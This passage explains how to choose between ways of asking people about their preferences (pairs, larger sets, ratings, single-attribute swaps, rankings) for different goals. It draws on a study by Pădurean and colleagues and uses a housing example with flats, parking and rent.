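Pădurean and colleagues chose pairs because people can't realistically scan a large pool of responses and pick the best one. This is a good reason not to show someone 1,000 responses at once, but a program could show five at a time. The researchers didn't test any interface for choosing from more than two responses, and they leave rankings to future work.

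### Matching the question to the goal

For finding one good option, ordinary pairs or small sets of real options are usually best. The program only has to learn about the trade-offs that separate the leading candidates, and it can stop when no other option is likely to be much better. If the pool is large, ratings can remove the weak options first, as long as they take little effort compared with comparisons. Swaps are less useful here because two of the best available flats will rarely differ in only one attribute.

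A full preference model has to predict choices among options the person hasn't seen, including ones that don't exist yet. If a CP-net is enough for this, swaps should make up most or all of the questions. If the program also has to predict trade-offs, it needs comparisons across attributes. It should then check whether the strength of a preference changes with the situation, for example by asking about parking and rent on both quiet and busy streets. When there are many attributes, showing a few at a time keeps the questions readable, but this works only if people can ignore the missing ones.

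Describing a population requires knowing how preferences vary between people, which single anonymous pairwise answers can obscure. Choices among three or more options help, and so do several linked answers from the same person. Full rankings of a small set provide both, if the set contains no near-duplicates and people rank the lower places carefully. A housing developer could learn from swaps alone how many tenants want a balcony and how many want parking, but not how many would give up one for the other.
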